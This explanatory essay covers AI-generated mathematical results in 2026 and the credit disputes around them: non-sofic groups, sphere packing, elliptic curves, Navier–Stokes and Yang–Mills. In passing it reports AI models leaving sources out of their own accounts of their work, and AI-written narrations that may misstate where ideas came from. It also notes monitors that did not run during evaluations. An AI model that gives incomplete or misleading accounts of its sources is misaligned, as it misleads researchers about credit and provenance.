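A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that includes the combination of any two of them and the reverse of each. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can reproduce any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. The integers under addition are a simple example. If 1,000 points are arranged in a circle and the integer k moves every point k places clockwise, then moving by 3 and then by 4 has the same effect as moving by 7. The circle therefore reproduces addition for small numbers, and a larger circle reproduces more of it. For other groups, the permutations may give wrong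 results at some points, as long as choosing better permutations can make the share of such points as small as one likes. Different operations must also send nearly every point to different places, because otherwise permutations that moved nothing would make every group sofic.

Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea of sofic groups in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss then asked whether every countable group is sofic. Gábor Elek and Endre Szabó proved that sofic groups satisfy two well-known conjectures, so a positive answer to Weiss's question would have proved both conjectures for all countable groups. For more than 25 years, nobody found a group that was not sofic.

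Astra's proof relies on two earlier theorems, one by Gábor Kun and one by Kun and Andreas Thom. The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics (2026), where Kun works, explains how they fit together. In outline:

1. Assume that the group is sofic. Some permutations then imitate it closely, and they define a network that links each point to the points they send it to.
2. Part of the group has Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity. Kun had proved that the network for such a part splits, after negligible changes, into expanders. These are networks so well connected that separating any large piece means cutting many links.
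3. Kun and Thom had proved that if a good enough imitation lives on a single expander, any group whose operations commute with the rigid part must itself be well approximated by finite groups.
4. Kun's theorem gives many expanders and the Kun–Thom theorem needs one. Astra developed a method for matching the separate expanders with one another and extracting a single imitation that the second theorem covers.
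5. A carefully chosen copy of Thompson's group V now violates the conclusion of the Kun–Thom theorem. The assumption was therefore false, and the group is not sofic.

The proof also needed a group that could contain both the rigid part and the copy of V. Astra found one among the invertible elements of a Leavitt algebra, a type of ring that goes back to a 1962 paper by W. G. Leavitt.

### Whether the combination was a contribution

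Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, but the magazine itself attributed the proof to "superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned at first, but found the result less novel once he read it as he would a human paper. Thom has since asked publicly whether his private ChatGPT sessions fed the model, Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports.

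The matching method seems to supply a step missing from earlier work, because neither theorem shows how to get from many expanders to one. There is also unusually good evidence that a skilled person would not readily have seen this step. Kun contributed to both theorems, which date from 2016 and 2019, so at least one person understood both thoroughly for seven years without publishing the step between them. This evidence is not conclusive, since he may have spent little of that time on the problem, but it is better than a guess, made after reading the proof, that the step was easy.

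Specialists also found the proof useful almost at once. Weisstein, in *Soficity Conjecture*, lists the follow-up work:

- Fournier-Facio constructed a non-sofic group that is torsion-free, which means that repeating an operation never leads back to the start unless the operation does nothing. His paper was out by mid-August.
- Kun and Thom strengthened the part of the argument about commuting operations, in a paper on a different family of non-sofic groups.
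- In October, Sandhu and Thom announced a non-sofic group that is hyperbolic, a class defined by a kind of negative curvature. The construction began as an AI-generated argument, which Thom reworked.
- Ersoy used that group to build non-sofic "Tarski monsters", infinite groups whose smaller subgroups are all cyclic and therefore sofic.

Kun, Thom and Fournier-Facio worked quickly once they had the proof, but none of them had taken the original step, so the speed of this work doesn't show that the step was easy. The list is good evidence that the proof contains something other people can use.

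### The sphere-packing bound

The dispute over sphere packing was more bitter. The problem is to find the largest share of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping, in this case in very high dimensions. Astra improved the upper limit on that share, using an approach that OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* credits to Gorbachev and to Cohn and Elkies.

The approach needs a function f that is zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more, and whose Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Suppose the balls have diameter 1, so that their centres are at least 1 apart, and add up f over all pairs of centres. Only the pairing of each centre with itself can contribute a positive amount, so the total is at most f(0) per ball. A classical identity, Poisson summation, expresses the same total through f̂ and shows that it is at least f̂(0) times the number of balls per unit of volume.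 Therefore

share of space filled ≤ (volume of one ball) × f(0) / f̂(0)

Every suitable f gives a valid limit, and some give lower limits than others. Astra worked out that the best limit of this kind falls roughly like 0.658^d as the number of dimensions d grows. The previous record, from 1978, was about 0.660^d. In 1,000 dimensions, this small difference makes the new limit lower by a factor of about 40, leaving aside factors that change more slowly.

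Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says that an argument the proof depends on first appeared in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented it as its own. Scientific American supports him on this but does not describe the argument or compare the two versions. Miller accused the company of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and said the pattern "points to research misconduct".

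OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". Miller had not questioned their correctness. The company changed the sentence about a decade without progress and promised small updates to the paper, which it revised on 6 August.

### Three separate faults

The critics' complaints cover a false account of the field, a missing citation and an exaggerated leap, and the evidence differs for each.

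The complaint that OpenAI gave a false account of earlier progress is the best supported. Most readers of its original sentence would have concluded that the field was stuck. Fournier-Facio points to the 2016 and 2019 papers as proof that it was not, and Astra's argument depends on both. OpenAI could defend the sentence by stressing the words "on the main result", since nobody had previously shown that a non-sofic group exists. Fournier-Facio blames the false account on a "big PR machine" more than on OpenAI's mathematicians, who he thinks did their best to credit the ideas in the paper.

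Scientific American reports that both disputed results used recent ideas without proper citation, but this looks doubtful for the non-sofic proof. On 4 August, two days before OpenAI revised the paper, the Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics reported that the manuscript named the two theorems as its principal inputs. The institute employs Kun and would have had good reason to complain if he had gone uncredited. The evidence for a missing citation is therefore much stronger for sphere packing, where the complaint comes from the uncredited author.

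Misconduct is a more serious charge than a missing citation. Under the US rules for federally funded research, plagiarism counts as misconduct only if it is committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI knew of Miller's argument and left it out. Recklessness is easier to argue, because Melanie Matchett Wood's criticism of the unit-distance paper in May had already given the company notice that its model's proofs could have this fault. The company then released ten results at once, though a specialist in each field could have looked for sources first.

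Whether anyone exaggerated the conceptual leap is mostly a matter of judgment. OpenAI's announcement implied that nobody had made headway for ten years, so readers would credit Astra with everything between the old state of the problem and the solution. That suggests something close to inventing a new theory, though the announcement never claimed Astra had done so. For non-sofic groups, the model contributed much less, namely the matching method and the choice of group. The magazine's picture of a patient puzzle-solver still understates this contribution, because one of the pieces was missing.

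### A new idea in Section 4

Readers can separate the new part of a proof from the old only if the write-up helps them. Henry Yuen, who works on quantum computing, found that one of the ten write-ups did not. Its result concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking, though they may share entangled particles. Suppose the best players win such a game 90% of the time. If they play 100 copies in separate rounds, they win them all with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If the referee asks the questions for all 100 copies at once, the players can coordinate their answers across the copies, which may improve their chances.

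In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance of winning every copy still shrinks at least as fast as some inverse power of the number of copies. If that power were 1/n, the chance of winning all of 100 copies could still be 1%. Astra proved that the chance shrinks exponentially, which Yuen had left open and always meant to return to. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, but it made little progress.

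Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, was pleased that the proof starts where his own paper stopped. But he was disappointed by the writing, which dwells on routine set-up and doesn't introduce the crucial step until Section 4, where it is presented as if it were obvious. That step is a transformation that aligns a collection of quantum states. When a human paper reads like this, he wonders what the writers are hiding.

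He expected to be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he could not see why anyone would have tried this approach, whether it belonged to some broader theory, or what else it might prove. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT these questions and came away frustrated. The Lean proof gave him no understanding either. He suspected that operator theorists and functional analysts already knew the techniques "in some collective fashion", and asked to hear from any who recognised them.

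One day after the release, a leading specialist on the problem could not tell how new the proof's central step was. If a proof presents every step in the same tone, the writing gives readers no sign that one is original and another comes from a 2016 paper.

### Narrations written afterwards

OpenAI also released a narration of how each proof came about. According to the collection's abstract, an AI model wrote these narrations after reading both the original chains of thought and the finished papers. They are therefore reconstructions made with the successful approach already known. Their stated aim is to explain why the successful arguments work, so they will tend to keep instructive detours and omit aimless ones.

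The sphere-packing chapter mostly reads like a good lecture, with each obstacle leading to the next idea. It does include a failed approach, which reached a radius of only about 0.28√d where the proof needed about 0.32√d, and it explains why no refinement could close the gap. The chapter cites earlier papers at several steps, but these citations don't show whether Astra looked the paper up, remembered it from training, or worked out the step alone and the narrator added the reference later. Yuen called the narration of the parallel-repetition proof "interesting but opaque", because it goes from the statement of the problem to a leap of intuition with nothing in between.

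Models have also left sources out of their accounts, as Epoch AI found when its agents wrote up their training methods. The raw chain of thought is better evidence than a model's own account but, like Aletheia's logs, it may not reveal an idea the model learned in training.

A tester could measure how far to trust such narrations by giving a model problems, each with a paper containing the key step, then having a second model narrate the logs and counting how often it names the paper. Without such a test, a narration is useful for understanding a proof but is weak evidence of where the proof came from.

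### Claude's elliptic curves

Anthropic's model Claude was involved in a similar dispute, over examples that came with no account of their origin. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists look for its rational points, where x and y are both fractions. A line through two of them usually meets the curve at a third, so a few starting points can generate many others. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed, and nobody knows whether it has a maximum. Noam Elkies, whose method with Cohn appears in the sphere-packing proof, found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. He and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024.

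On 20 August 2026 someone using the name "ranksunbounded" posted a curve of rank at least 30 to a public leaderboard, and one of rank at least 31 followed three days later. The leaderboard now credits both curves to Claude with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell. Anyone can confirm the ranks by checking that the listed points are independent. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell used an internal version of Claude and a relatively simple prompt. Both know the field well, though, and could have told Claude where to look even in a simple prompt.

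Claude's rank-30 curve was the first to be published, but MathWorld's *Elliptic Curve Rank* records that Elkies and Klagsbrun had found a different one in September 2025. They announced it only after Claude's appeared, so a literature search in August would not have found it.

In October a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted the number theorist Álvaro Lozano-Robledo as saying that somebody else had to "reverse engineer" Claude's examples to show that they exploited work by Elkies and by Elkies and Klagsbrun. The quotation does not identify the person who traced the curves or the curves themselves, which are probably the two from August.

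Elkies's own evidence fits this only partly. His method cuts a K3 surface into infinitely many elliptic curves, or slices, one for each value of a number t. He chose a surface and a way of slicing it that give a typical slice 17 independent points, the most possible for such a surface. He then searched for slices with more, and the one at t = −9529/5471 was his curve of rank 28. In *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (25 August 2026), Elkies reports that Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method and that neither of their curves is among his slices.

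Both statements could be true. The same surface can be sliced in more than one way. Elkies writes that, as far as he knows, every curve of rank above 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from a high-rank slicing of this surface. Claude may have used a different slicing, or applied Elkies's published search techniques to another surface. Claude also didn't need Elkies's unpublished equation for the surface, because Michael Rubinstein had reconstructed it in August with help from Claude and Grok.

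In *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions*, Costa and Lozano-Robledo (2026) credit the first curves of rank at least 31 to Alpöge and Howell, "with the help of Claude", and report that Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li have since reached rank 32. Lozano-Robledo's complaint is about the method, where any new idea would be, and not about who found the curves first. Anthropic seems to have published neither an account of the method nor a reply. The prompt and the family of curves that Claude searched would probably be enough to settle how much of the method was Elkies's.

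## The Navier–Stokes dispute over where the ideas came from

The elliptic-curve dispute was about published methods, but in September 2026 two mathematicians asked whether an OpenAI model had learned from their unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had found the record curves with Claude, had spent almost a year studying whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. Throughout the project, they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. About twelve hours after they released their results, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the most famous problem in the field.

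### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity and p is its pressure. The viscosity ν measures internal friction, and f is an outside force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. With no viscosity, the equations become the Euler equations.

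In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could determine whether fluid motion that starts smooth must stay smooth. Its official description accepts a proof of any one of four statements. According to A and B, motion with no outside force always stays smooth, either in infinite space (A) or in a space that repeats (B). According to C and D, smooth motion can break down in those same two settings, where a smooth outside force is allowed.

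OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of C and D. A smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and within a finite time the fluid's speed grows without limit, although its energy stays finite. "Smooth" means that the force can be differentiated any number of times, so the unlimited speed does not come from an infinite force. The proof, in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, covers every positive viscosity.

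The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks. Its scaling shows how the speed can become infinite while the energy does not. In the version by Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, the breakdown happens at time t = 1. If λ = √(1 − t), the radius of the core shrinks like λ, its length shrinks like λ^(1 − δ) and its speed grows like λ^(−1 − δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. The core's kinetic energy is roughly its speed squared times its volume:

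(λ^(−1 − δ))² × λ² × λ^(1 − δ) = λ^(1 − 3δ)

When the radius has shrunk by a factor of 1,000, the speed has grown slightly more than a thousandfold, and the energy in the core has fallen nearly a thousandfold.

This vortex doesn't satisfy the equations exactly, and treating the leftover terms as the outside force would make that force infinite too. The agents therefore shaped the vortex so that most of the leftover is a stress, a push between neighbouring parts of the fluid. They then added rapid oscillations whose average push cancels the stress, as *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains. After repeated corrections, the remaining terms are smooth and can serve as the outside force f.

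Most specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians proved on 17 September that the breakdown disappears if the force is removed. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but the main problem is not.

### The earlier programme

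Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of attacking the problem with a carefully built force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes their technique as an infinite cascade of layers, each a well-behaved flow with a smooth force. The combined flow breaks down, but the sum of infinitely many smooth forces can be rough.

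The forces Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used were too rough for the Clay problem. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) compares the results. For the Euler equations, they could guarantee only one derivative of the force. With Zheng, they extended the method to a version of Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction. Buckmaster and Alpöge then made the force fully smooth for the Euler equations, with help from Claude and Codex.

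Accounts differ on how closely OpenAI's proof follows this programme. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that it used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while OpenAI maintains that the proofs "differ significantly". Both descriptions can be right. Both approaches build a flow that breaks down, correct it to very high accuracy and use the force to absorb the remaining error. But the earlier programme uses layers that amplify finer and finer oscillations, while OpenAI's proof uses one shrinking vortex and oscillations that cancel its stress. The shared strategy was already in print, so the resemblance alone is not evidence of a leak.

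### What happened when

Both sides have published accounts of the weeks before the announcement.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a breakdown of the Euler equations with a smooth force, and have a Lean check by 22 August | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI staff hear a rumour that somebody has solved two Millennium Prize problems, and set agents to work on all the open ones | OpenAI |
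| 3 September | Buckmaster has heard through Alpöge that news of their progress has reached OpenAI | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started | OpenAI |
| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check and tells Buckmaster about the proof in calls that afternoon | Both |
| 7 September | Buckmaster posts the pair's results shortly before midnight | Both |
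| 8 September | OpenAI releases its proof | Both |

Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour, but they disagree about how much people guided the agents. In passages quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster says OpenAI's description, "very little human input", turned out to be untrue. He also says the company took some time to agree that it had sent its first prompt after news of the pair's work arrived.

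Sébastien Bubeck answered for OpenAI in posts covered by The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. He also points out that his first message to Alpöge offered to share everything, including the human prompts. The two sides give conflicting accounts of their talks about authorship, but these took place after the agents had finished.

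### How the agents could have reached the proof

The rumour certainly affected the choice of problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company wanted to see whether its model could match what Anthropic's had supposedly done. Later that week, 25 Fields medallists criticised the race. Hearing that somebody has solved a problem is useful because it suggests that the problem is within reach, but hearing the method as well would be much more useful.

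The evidence suggests that it did not. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn on the call that the pair had solved the Euler problem and not Navier–Stokes. His first message to Alpöge fits this account. In it he gave the pair "all the academic accolades" for the Navier–Stokes result, which he would have had little reason to do if he had known what they had proved. But the message doesn't show what everyone else at OpenAI had heard.

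Buckmaster was suspicious mainly because of the outside force. According to Live Science, he wrote that hearing the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" because almost nobody he knew was working on that approach. Martínez-Zoroa told Howlett that most other groups were studying the problem without a force. If OpenAI had given its agents an open-ended question, it would be surprising for them to arrive at this unpopular version.

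But OpenAI says it gave every version of the problem to some group of agents, including C and D. Those versions come from the official description of 2000, and C was still under public discussion. *Blow-up and uniqueness of Leray-Hopf solutions to forced Navier-Stokes equations* (June 2026) describes C as unresolved and constructs breakdowns with forces less smooth than C requires. C is also easier to prove than a breakdown without a force. A force of zero is smooth, so any unforced breakdown would prove C, but C also allows infinitely many other forces. A system told to look for a breakdown by any permitted means therefore had good reason to use a force.

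Later prompts gave the agents more direction. After the agents solved a version of the Euler problem, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. OpenAI says these prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. People therefore chose where to concentrate effort and which ideas to spread, even if they wrote none of the mathematics. OpenAI's account describes the prompts without quoting them, so readers can't check whether any contained an outside hint.

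Published work could have supplied the general strategy. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the model had probably been trained on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. OpenAI's separate paper on the Euler equations cites one of their results with Zheng. Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers could not have been in the stored copy, because they came out two days after the agents finished. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are the heroes of the story. If the strategy came from their published work, that would explain the resemblance without any use of private drafts, but the model would not have originated the strategy.

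The Euler results are the best evidence that the agents derived a substantial part of the mathematics. Buckmaster and Alpöge proved a breakdown with a smooth outside force. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents worked for about 50 hours and proved a breakdown with no outside force. Their theorem is stronger because it implies the forced version, in which the force can be zero. Buckmaster and Alpöge had not proved it, so the agents cannot have copied the full proof from the pair's drafts. Bubeck told reporters that the methods were also totally different.

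The same reasoning applies to Navier–Stokes. According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for an easier version of the equations. Getting from that proof, or from the published papers, to the full result took further work, which OpenAI's staff say they couldn't have done. The group of agents that succeeded numbered about 10,000 and exchanged 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. Private drafts could still have helped, because a model could learn a technique from one problem and apply it to another.

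### From "cannot rule out" to "impossible"

In its announcement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it could not rule out, though it was unlikely, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. De-identifying a conversation removes its link to a person but can leave every idea in a mathematical draft intact.

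The next evening OpenAI gave the *New York Times* a stronger denial. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company as saying that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. OpenAI does not explain in the quotation how it had become certain in a day.

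The two statements are compatible because the second is much narrower. It goes back only to about 9 July, although the project had lasted almost a year, and it covers Buckmaster's Codex prompts but not Alpöge's prompts or anyone's use of other OpenAI products. It does include Buckmaster's prompts from the weeks around the 15 August breakthrough, so if it is true, what he typed into Codex about the finished Euler proof did not help OpenAI's model.

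His earlier drafts, from a period when he says progress was slow, remain a possible influence. A model could have learned from them how to work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's techniques, but it could also have learned this from the published papers. Training on the drafts is therefore possible but not needed to explain the known facts.

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the pair's drafts depends on the type of account they used. OpenAI has said that it doesn't train on business customers' data by default and that consumers can choose in their settings. The Next Web lists the pair's products and plans among the facts that would help settle the dispute. The rules can also change. On 30 October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue users that it would train on sessions from personal accounts starting 29 November, with no separate way to opt out. Within hours, it promised to add one, according to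 AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026). The October announcement doesn't show which terms applied to the pair's drafts.

### Thom's chats about expanders

The announcement also revived a question about Astra's non-sofic group. Andreas Thom, whose work the proof builds on, had emailed OpenAI in August to say that he and a colleague in Dresden had been discussing "the expander matching problem" with ChatGPT for months. He asked whether the model had been trained on those conversations or could read them while it worked. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI's Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician's Private ChatGPT Conversations?* quotes the email.

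Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied, "that did not happen". Thom thinks this can only have answered the second part of his question, and he called the reply dishonest after seeing that OpenAI had been more careful about Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI had not publicly addressed Thom's posts when Notebookcheck reported the exchange on 10 September. Sellke's answer may still be true, but Thom objects that the company gave no basis for it.

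The question matters because matching the expanders was the step Astra had to add to the published theorems. Thom also says he was surprised that Astra took the same route he had, since most researchers preferred an approach through quantum games. He turned off training on his chats on 29 June, about a month before OpenAI announced the result, but opting out does not remove earlier eligible chats, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026).

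But the theorems had been in print for years, and a careful reader could see that they left a gap. Thom has not claimed to have proof that OpenAI used his chats, but the chats could be useful evidence. If they contain only the matching problem, they could have given Astra a question but not its solution. If they contain an unusual step that also appears in Astra's proof and nowhere in the literature, a leak becomes much more likely. Without OpenAI's help, a neutral specialist could compare the chats, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, with Astra's proof and the literature.

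### Ways to trace an idea

Comparing documents can reveal a suspicious similarity but not how it arose. The company that trained the model has more direct methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Private files that staff or agents opened during the work | Anything the model learned in training | Little, if the company kept the logs |
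| Text search of training data | Copied passages and distinctive formulas | Reworded ideas | An index of all the data |
| Dated training snapshots | Whether a version from before the drafts can do the same work | Why a later version does better | A repeat run for each version |
| Influence functions | Training examples that made an output more likely | The difference between two sources with the same idea | Heavy computation on the whole model |
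| Retraining without the drafts | Whether the drafts changed the success rate | Small effects, unless there are many runs | A second training run and many repeat runs |

An auditor could use access logs to check the statement by Noam Brown of OpenAI that nobody looked at the pair's prompts, but the logs are only as reliable as the system that records them. Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations, and The Next Web notes that no monitor caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. The auditor could also examine the agents' own messages and reasoning, but the Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 100 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read them, so the auditor would have to search them with software.

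A text search would look for distinctive strings from the drafts, such as an unusual formula or the name of a lemma, and would still work if users' names had been removed. The Allen Institute for AI has shown that such searches are practical at scale with OLMoTrace, a tool released in 2025 that matches a model's output to passages among trillions of tokens of training text within seconds. This is possible because the institute publishes its models' training data.

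To use dated snapshots, a company needs saved versions of the model and a record of each version's training data. If a version whose data ended before 15 August also finds the Navier–Stokes proof, the model didn't need the pair's finished Euler proof. A failure would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version during the run, and that version might simply be better at mathematics. The company could test Buckmaster's suspicion more directly by giving an old version the official problem statement a thousand times and counting how often it used an outside force. This would take less computation than finding another proof.

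Influence functions estimate how much a single training example affected an output. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. The influence of a training example z on an output y is

I(z, y) = ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on the training example would change if each parameter increased slightly, and ∇L(y) does the same for the output. The Hessian H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the current parameters. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the training example's gradient into an estimate of how far the example moved the parameters. The ᵀ means the formula multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the products. A positive result means the example made the output more likely.

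Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradients are −2 for the draft and −3 for a line of the proof, and H is 4. The influence is (−3) × (−2) / 4 = 1.5. If the draft was one of 1,000 training examples, removing it would raise the loss on that line by about 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.0015.

For a model with a trillion parameters, H would have 10²⁴ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The approximation works best for small changes to a model that has finished training and is less suited to training by trial and error. In this dispute, a draft and a published paper by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa might both score highly because they contain the same technique. The auditor would need to score both the final proof and the message in which an agent first proposed the approach, because the drafts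 could have affected the choice of direction without affecting the finished text.

Retraining gives the most direct answer, because it compares two models that differ only in whether they trained on the drafts. It is also by far the most expensive method. Chance affects each attempt at a proof, so one run per model would not be enough. Suppose the original model succeeded in eight of ten runs and the retrained model in three of ten. If the drafts made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. At an assumed $3 million per run, those twenty runs would cost $60 million, plus the cost of training the second model.

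Outsiders can't use any of the methods in the table on a closed model, because they don't have its parameters, training data, saved versions or logs. OpenAI could not simply publish all of this, since the data may include other people's private conversations, but it could let an independent auditor search the data under a confidentiality agreement. On 22 September the company said outside groups would be able to assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Permission to test a model's behaviour would not be enough to trace a draft through its training data.

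Peter Woit of Columbia University asks for less in *A Modest Proposal*. He wants mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document which agents and training data it used, and what prompts it gave the agents and when. Dated prompts would show whether the choice of a forced approach came from the official problem statement or from something more specific, but not what the model had learned from earlier conversations.

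Researchers can also set up a test before they use a company's tools. They could invent a distinctive name for a lemma, use it only in private drafts, and later check whether a newly released model can state the lemma when given the name. If it can, the drafts very probably reached the training data. If it can't, the model may still have learned the idea without retaining the name.

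## Expert committees and the Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof itself, and the argument about credit came afterwards. Seven weeks later, it gave the material for a physics result to David Gross, a Nobel prizewinner at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara, and let a committee he had assembled decide when anyone else would see it.

The physics result was one of three discoveries announced on 26 October 2026 in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to act as "shepherds". According to 字母榜's *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), the shepherds were to understand and verify the proofs, explain them, check how they credited earlier work and decide how to release them. The shepherds recommended a different plan for each result.

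| Result | Who examines it | What was public at first |
|---|---|---|
| Kakeya conjecture, on how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction | Any mathematicians who organise themselves to do it | The AI-written manuscripts |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how hard some computing problems are | An outside group of computer scientists | The manuscript and the Lean proof |
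| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory and larger theories built on it | Gross's committee | Nothing |

The larger theories were quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks to Yang–Mills theory, and "completions" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the existence of Yang–Mills theory as a subproblem of this material. The committee began with that subproblem and has so far given a verdict only on it.

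### What it means for the theory to exist

Yang–Mills theories describe electromagnetism and both nuclear forces. Physicists get accurate predictions from them with approximations and simulations. But nobody had defined the exact theory by axioms and proved that the axioms made sense, as the physics blog 4gravitons (2026) explains in *Yang-Mills Exists*. Doing so is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that there is a "mass gap", meaning that exciting the field takes at least some minimum amount of energy.

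OpenAI's proof starts by dividing spacetime into small cells, according to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*. On a finite grid, every average that a physicist might want is an ordinary integral, so the theory certainly exists there. The difficulty is to shrink the spacing a towards zero and show that the averages settle down to sensible limits. The strength of the interaction, g, has to change along the way, roughly as

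g² ∝ 1 / log(L/a)

where L is a fixed reference length. Reducing the spacing from a thousandth of L to a millionth halves g². Gross shared his Nobel Prize for discovering this weakening at short distances, known as asymptotic freedom. Earlier attempts to construct the theory had run into trouble at the passage from the grid to continuous spacetime.

### Five physicists and four statements

Gross chose four colleagues. Arthur Jaffe is a leading figure in making such theories rigorous, and wrote the official description of the prize problem with Edward Witten. Michael Douglas has followed progress on the problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically strong physicists who, as far as 4gravitons knows, had no direct connection to the problem. The five were to check whether the proof was correct and whether it gave fair credit.

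In its first statement, the committee explained that it felt responsible for checking the claim carefully before distributing it. The second, dated 3 November, was a progress report. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the proof itself with the informal argument. They attached a list of the committee's rules and procedures, and promised a full day's notice before releasing any AI-produced material.

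By 12 November the committee had confirmed the proof and published the files. In the fourth statement, on 25 November, the committee described what had gone wrong with the submission and changed its policy on holding material back.

### The theorem proved and the theorem announced

Lean had already verified that the proof was valid. In the fourth statement, Douglas and colleagues write that the hard question was whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

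The statement does not describe the weakness, but a simplified example shows how one can arise. Suppose the formal theorem were only that some four-dimensional quantum field theory satisfies the standard axioms. A theory of particles that never interact satisfies them, and mathematicians constructed such theories decades ago. A computer could therefore accept a proof of this theorem that had nothing to do with Yang–Mills theory. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description by Jaffe and Witten, guards against this. It also requires the theory to contain quantities that correspond to those built from the Yang–Mills field and that behave at short distances as asymptotic freedom predicts.

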